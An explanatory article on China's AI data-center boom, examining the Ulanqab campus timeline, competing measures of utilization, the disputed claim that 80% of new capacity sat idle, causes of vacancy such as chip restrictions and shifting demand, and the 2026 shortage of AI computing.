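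The Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, which the energy company Envision is building, is easier to check. State media announced on August 7 that it had been "completed and put into operation" the day before, with a planned capacity of 2 GW (Global Times, *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan*, 2026). SemiAnalysis researchers who visited in September found that Envision had built the first 120 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. The researchers expect up to 800 MW of IT capacity by the end of 2027.

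Al Jazeera's analysts found farmland and a small village on the site in satellite images from July 2025. They report that Envision handed the first phase, with about 200 MW, to its customers in late October 2026 (Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*). The 120 MW and 200 MW figures may measure different things. Either way, the phase that state media called complete in August was 6–10% of the planned campus, and customers received it more than two months later. Going from fields to a working first phase in about 15 months is still remarkably fast.

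### Four ways to measure an idle center

A data center can be busy by one measure and idle by another. Suppose one has room for 1,000 racks. Tenants have leased 900, put servers in 760 and switched on 600, and the chips in those 600 are computing half the time.

| Measure | Calculation | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Racks let | 900 ÷ 1,000 | 90% |
| Racks with servers | 760 ÷ 1,000 | 76% |
| Racks switched on | 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |
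| Chips computing | 600 × 50% ÷ 1,000 | 30% |

Headlines could describe this center as 10% empty or 70% idle.

The best-known figure, that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused, comes from a March 26, 2025 article in MIT Technology Review (2025). Its reporter, Caiwei Chen, interviewed contractors, project managers and an executive at a company that sells GPU servers, but the figure came from Chinese news outlets, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* then ran a subheading that 80% of new data-center capacity was unused, dropping "up to" and replacing "computing resources", which suggests chips, with "capacity", which suggests buildings.

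The 80% figure applies only to new facilities. If new centers made up a fifth of the national total and were 20% full, while older ones were 70% full, the national rate would be 60%, which is also the target of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Sixth Tone describes the target as getting at least 60% of data centers "online" by the end of the year, but Chinese targets of this kind normally refer to racks with servers in them, so a center could meet the target without doing any computing.

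A third number, an average utilization of 32%, appeared in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. One reader's comment compared it with empty racks in the United States. That comparison is wrong if the 32% measures how much of their capacity the servers use, because a full data center can still have low server utilization. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figure for US inference servers in 2030 is 20%, although US data centers have almost no vacancy.

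Electricity use is a rough, independent check on the reports of idle data centers. BloombergNEF expects Chinese data centers' consumption to rise 151% to 329 TWh by 2030, which implies about 131 TWh now, or an average draw of 15 GW. That is 62% of the 24 GW of capacity SemiAnalysis estimates. If 80% of the country's capacity were switched off, consumption would be far lower. But BloombergNEF's starting figure is also an estimate, and may already assume a typical occupancy.

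### Why so many centers had no customers

Developers in China announced more than 500 data-center projects in 2023 and 2024 and had completed at least 150 of them, according to TechSpot's account of an MIT Technology Review article.

Local governments wanted new investment after the property market slumped, and they competed for data centers whether or not the centers had users. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* blames this rivalry for speculative overbuilding and for computing networks too fragmented to share work. Some investors were also new to the business. One of MIT Technology Review's sources, a real-estate contractor, had moved into AI infrastructure in 2023.

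Many centers also had the wrong chips. US export controls block Nvidia's best chips, and at the peak traders were selling smuggled H100s for up to 200,000 yuan ($28,000). Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese alternatives bug-prone and poorly documented, so a customer who could rent Nvidia chips elsewhere had little reason to switch.

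Distance from users is a weaker explanation for idle data centers in Inner Mongolia than critics suggest. They argue that western centers are too far away for tasks that need quick replies. But Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is about 400 km from Beijing, and light takes about four milliseconds to make the round trip through optical fiber, a delay a chatbot user would not notice. Officials in Horinger say that more than 80% of the area's computing serves Beijing. Distance matters more for sites in Gansu or Guizhou, and for any site with poor network connections.

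The fourth cause was a change in customer demand. Investors had planned to rent GPUs to companies that trained their own models. After DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could use, many companies stopped training and only needed to run finished models, which favors different hardware and locations.

The shortage of customers had largely ended by 2026, because running models now takes so much computing. Rising demand does not fix the wrong chips or weak networks. The main question is therefore how many of the empty centers lacked only customers, and no public count separates them from the rest.

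### Surplus and shortage at the same time

The government has responded with restrictions and spending. BloombergNEF reports that large projects now need central approval before construction, to prevent speculative and duplicate sites, and that operators in the national hubs must keep their centers occupied to a set level. Beijing has also announced plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan (roughly $300 billion) on data centers over five years, according to SBS. Centers that use Chinese chips can get lower taxes and cheaper power and water. These incentives help domestic chipmakers, but they also encourage operators to install chips that customers had avoided. The occupancy rule could similarly encourage operators to install servers that do little work if it counts only whether servers are installed.

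Sources from 2026 mostly describe a shortage of AI computing. Világgazdaság reports that the price of renting AI chips is rising and that oversupply does not look like a serious threat to the current wave of building. In July the AI company Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers so it could serve its existing ones. Yet vacancy remains high, which Everlyn and colleagues attribute to the industry's history of serving many small tenants. They write that this left it with "overbuild and high vacancy alongside an AI capacity shortage." A half-empty hall from 2018 with ordinary racks can't take modern AI servers without a refit, so it adds to the vacancy rate without easing the shortage.

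Some new halls are also empty, for a different reason. Goldman Sachs found in July that tenants were moving into new space more slowly than expected, partly because both Chinese and imported chips were scarce, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*. These tenants have signed leases, but their servers have not arrived. Analysts would read slow occupancy in an American market as a sign of weak demand, but in China it can be a sign of a chip shortage.

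The shortage may be worse than it looks in H100-equivalents. Goldman estimates that servers with Huawei's 910B or 910C chips produce a sixth to a third as much AI output a day as servers with Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. If that applied to the 113,000 Huawei chips at Horinger, the campus would produce as much as about 19,000 to 38,000 H800s, less than half its rated computing power.

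Chinese companies are also looking for computing abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect these companies' leases of foreign data centers to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW, in addition to the hundreds of thousands of GPUs they rent from Western clouds. A count of sites inside China leaves out this foreign capacity, and trackers in Malaysia or the United States would record the same buildings as local capacity.
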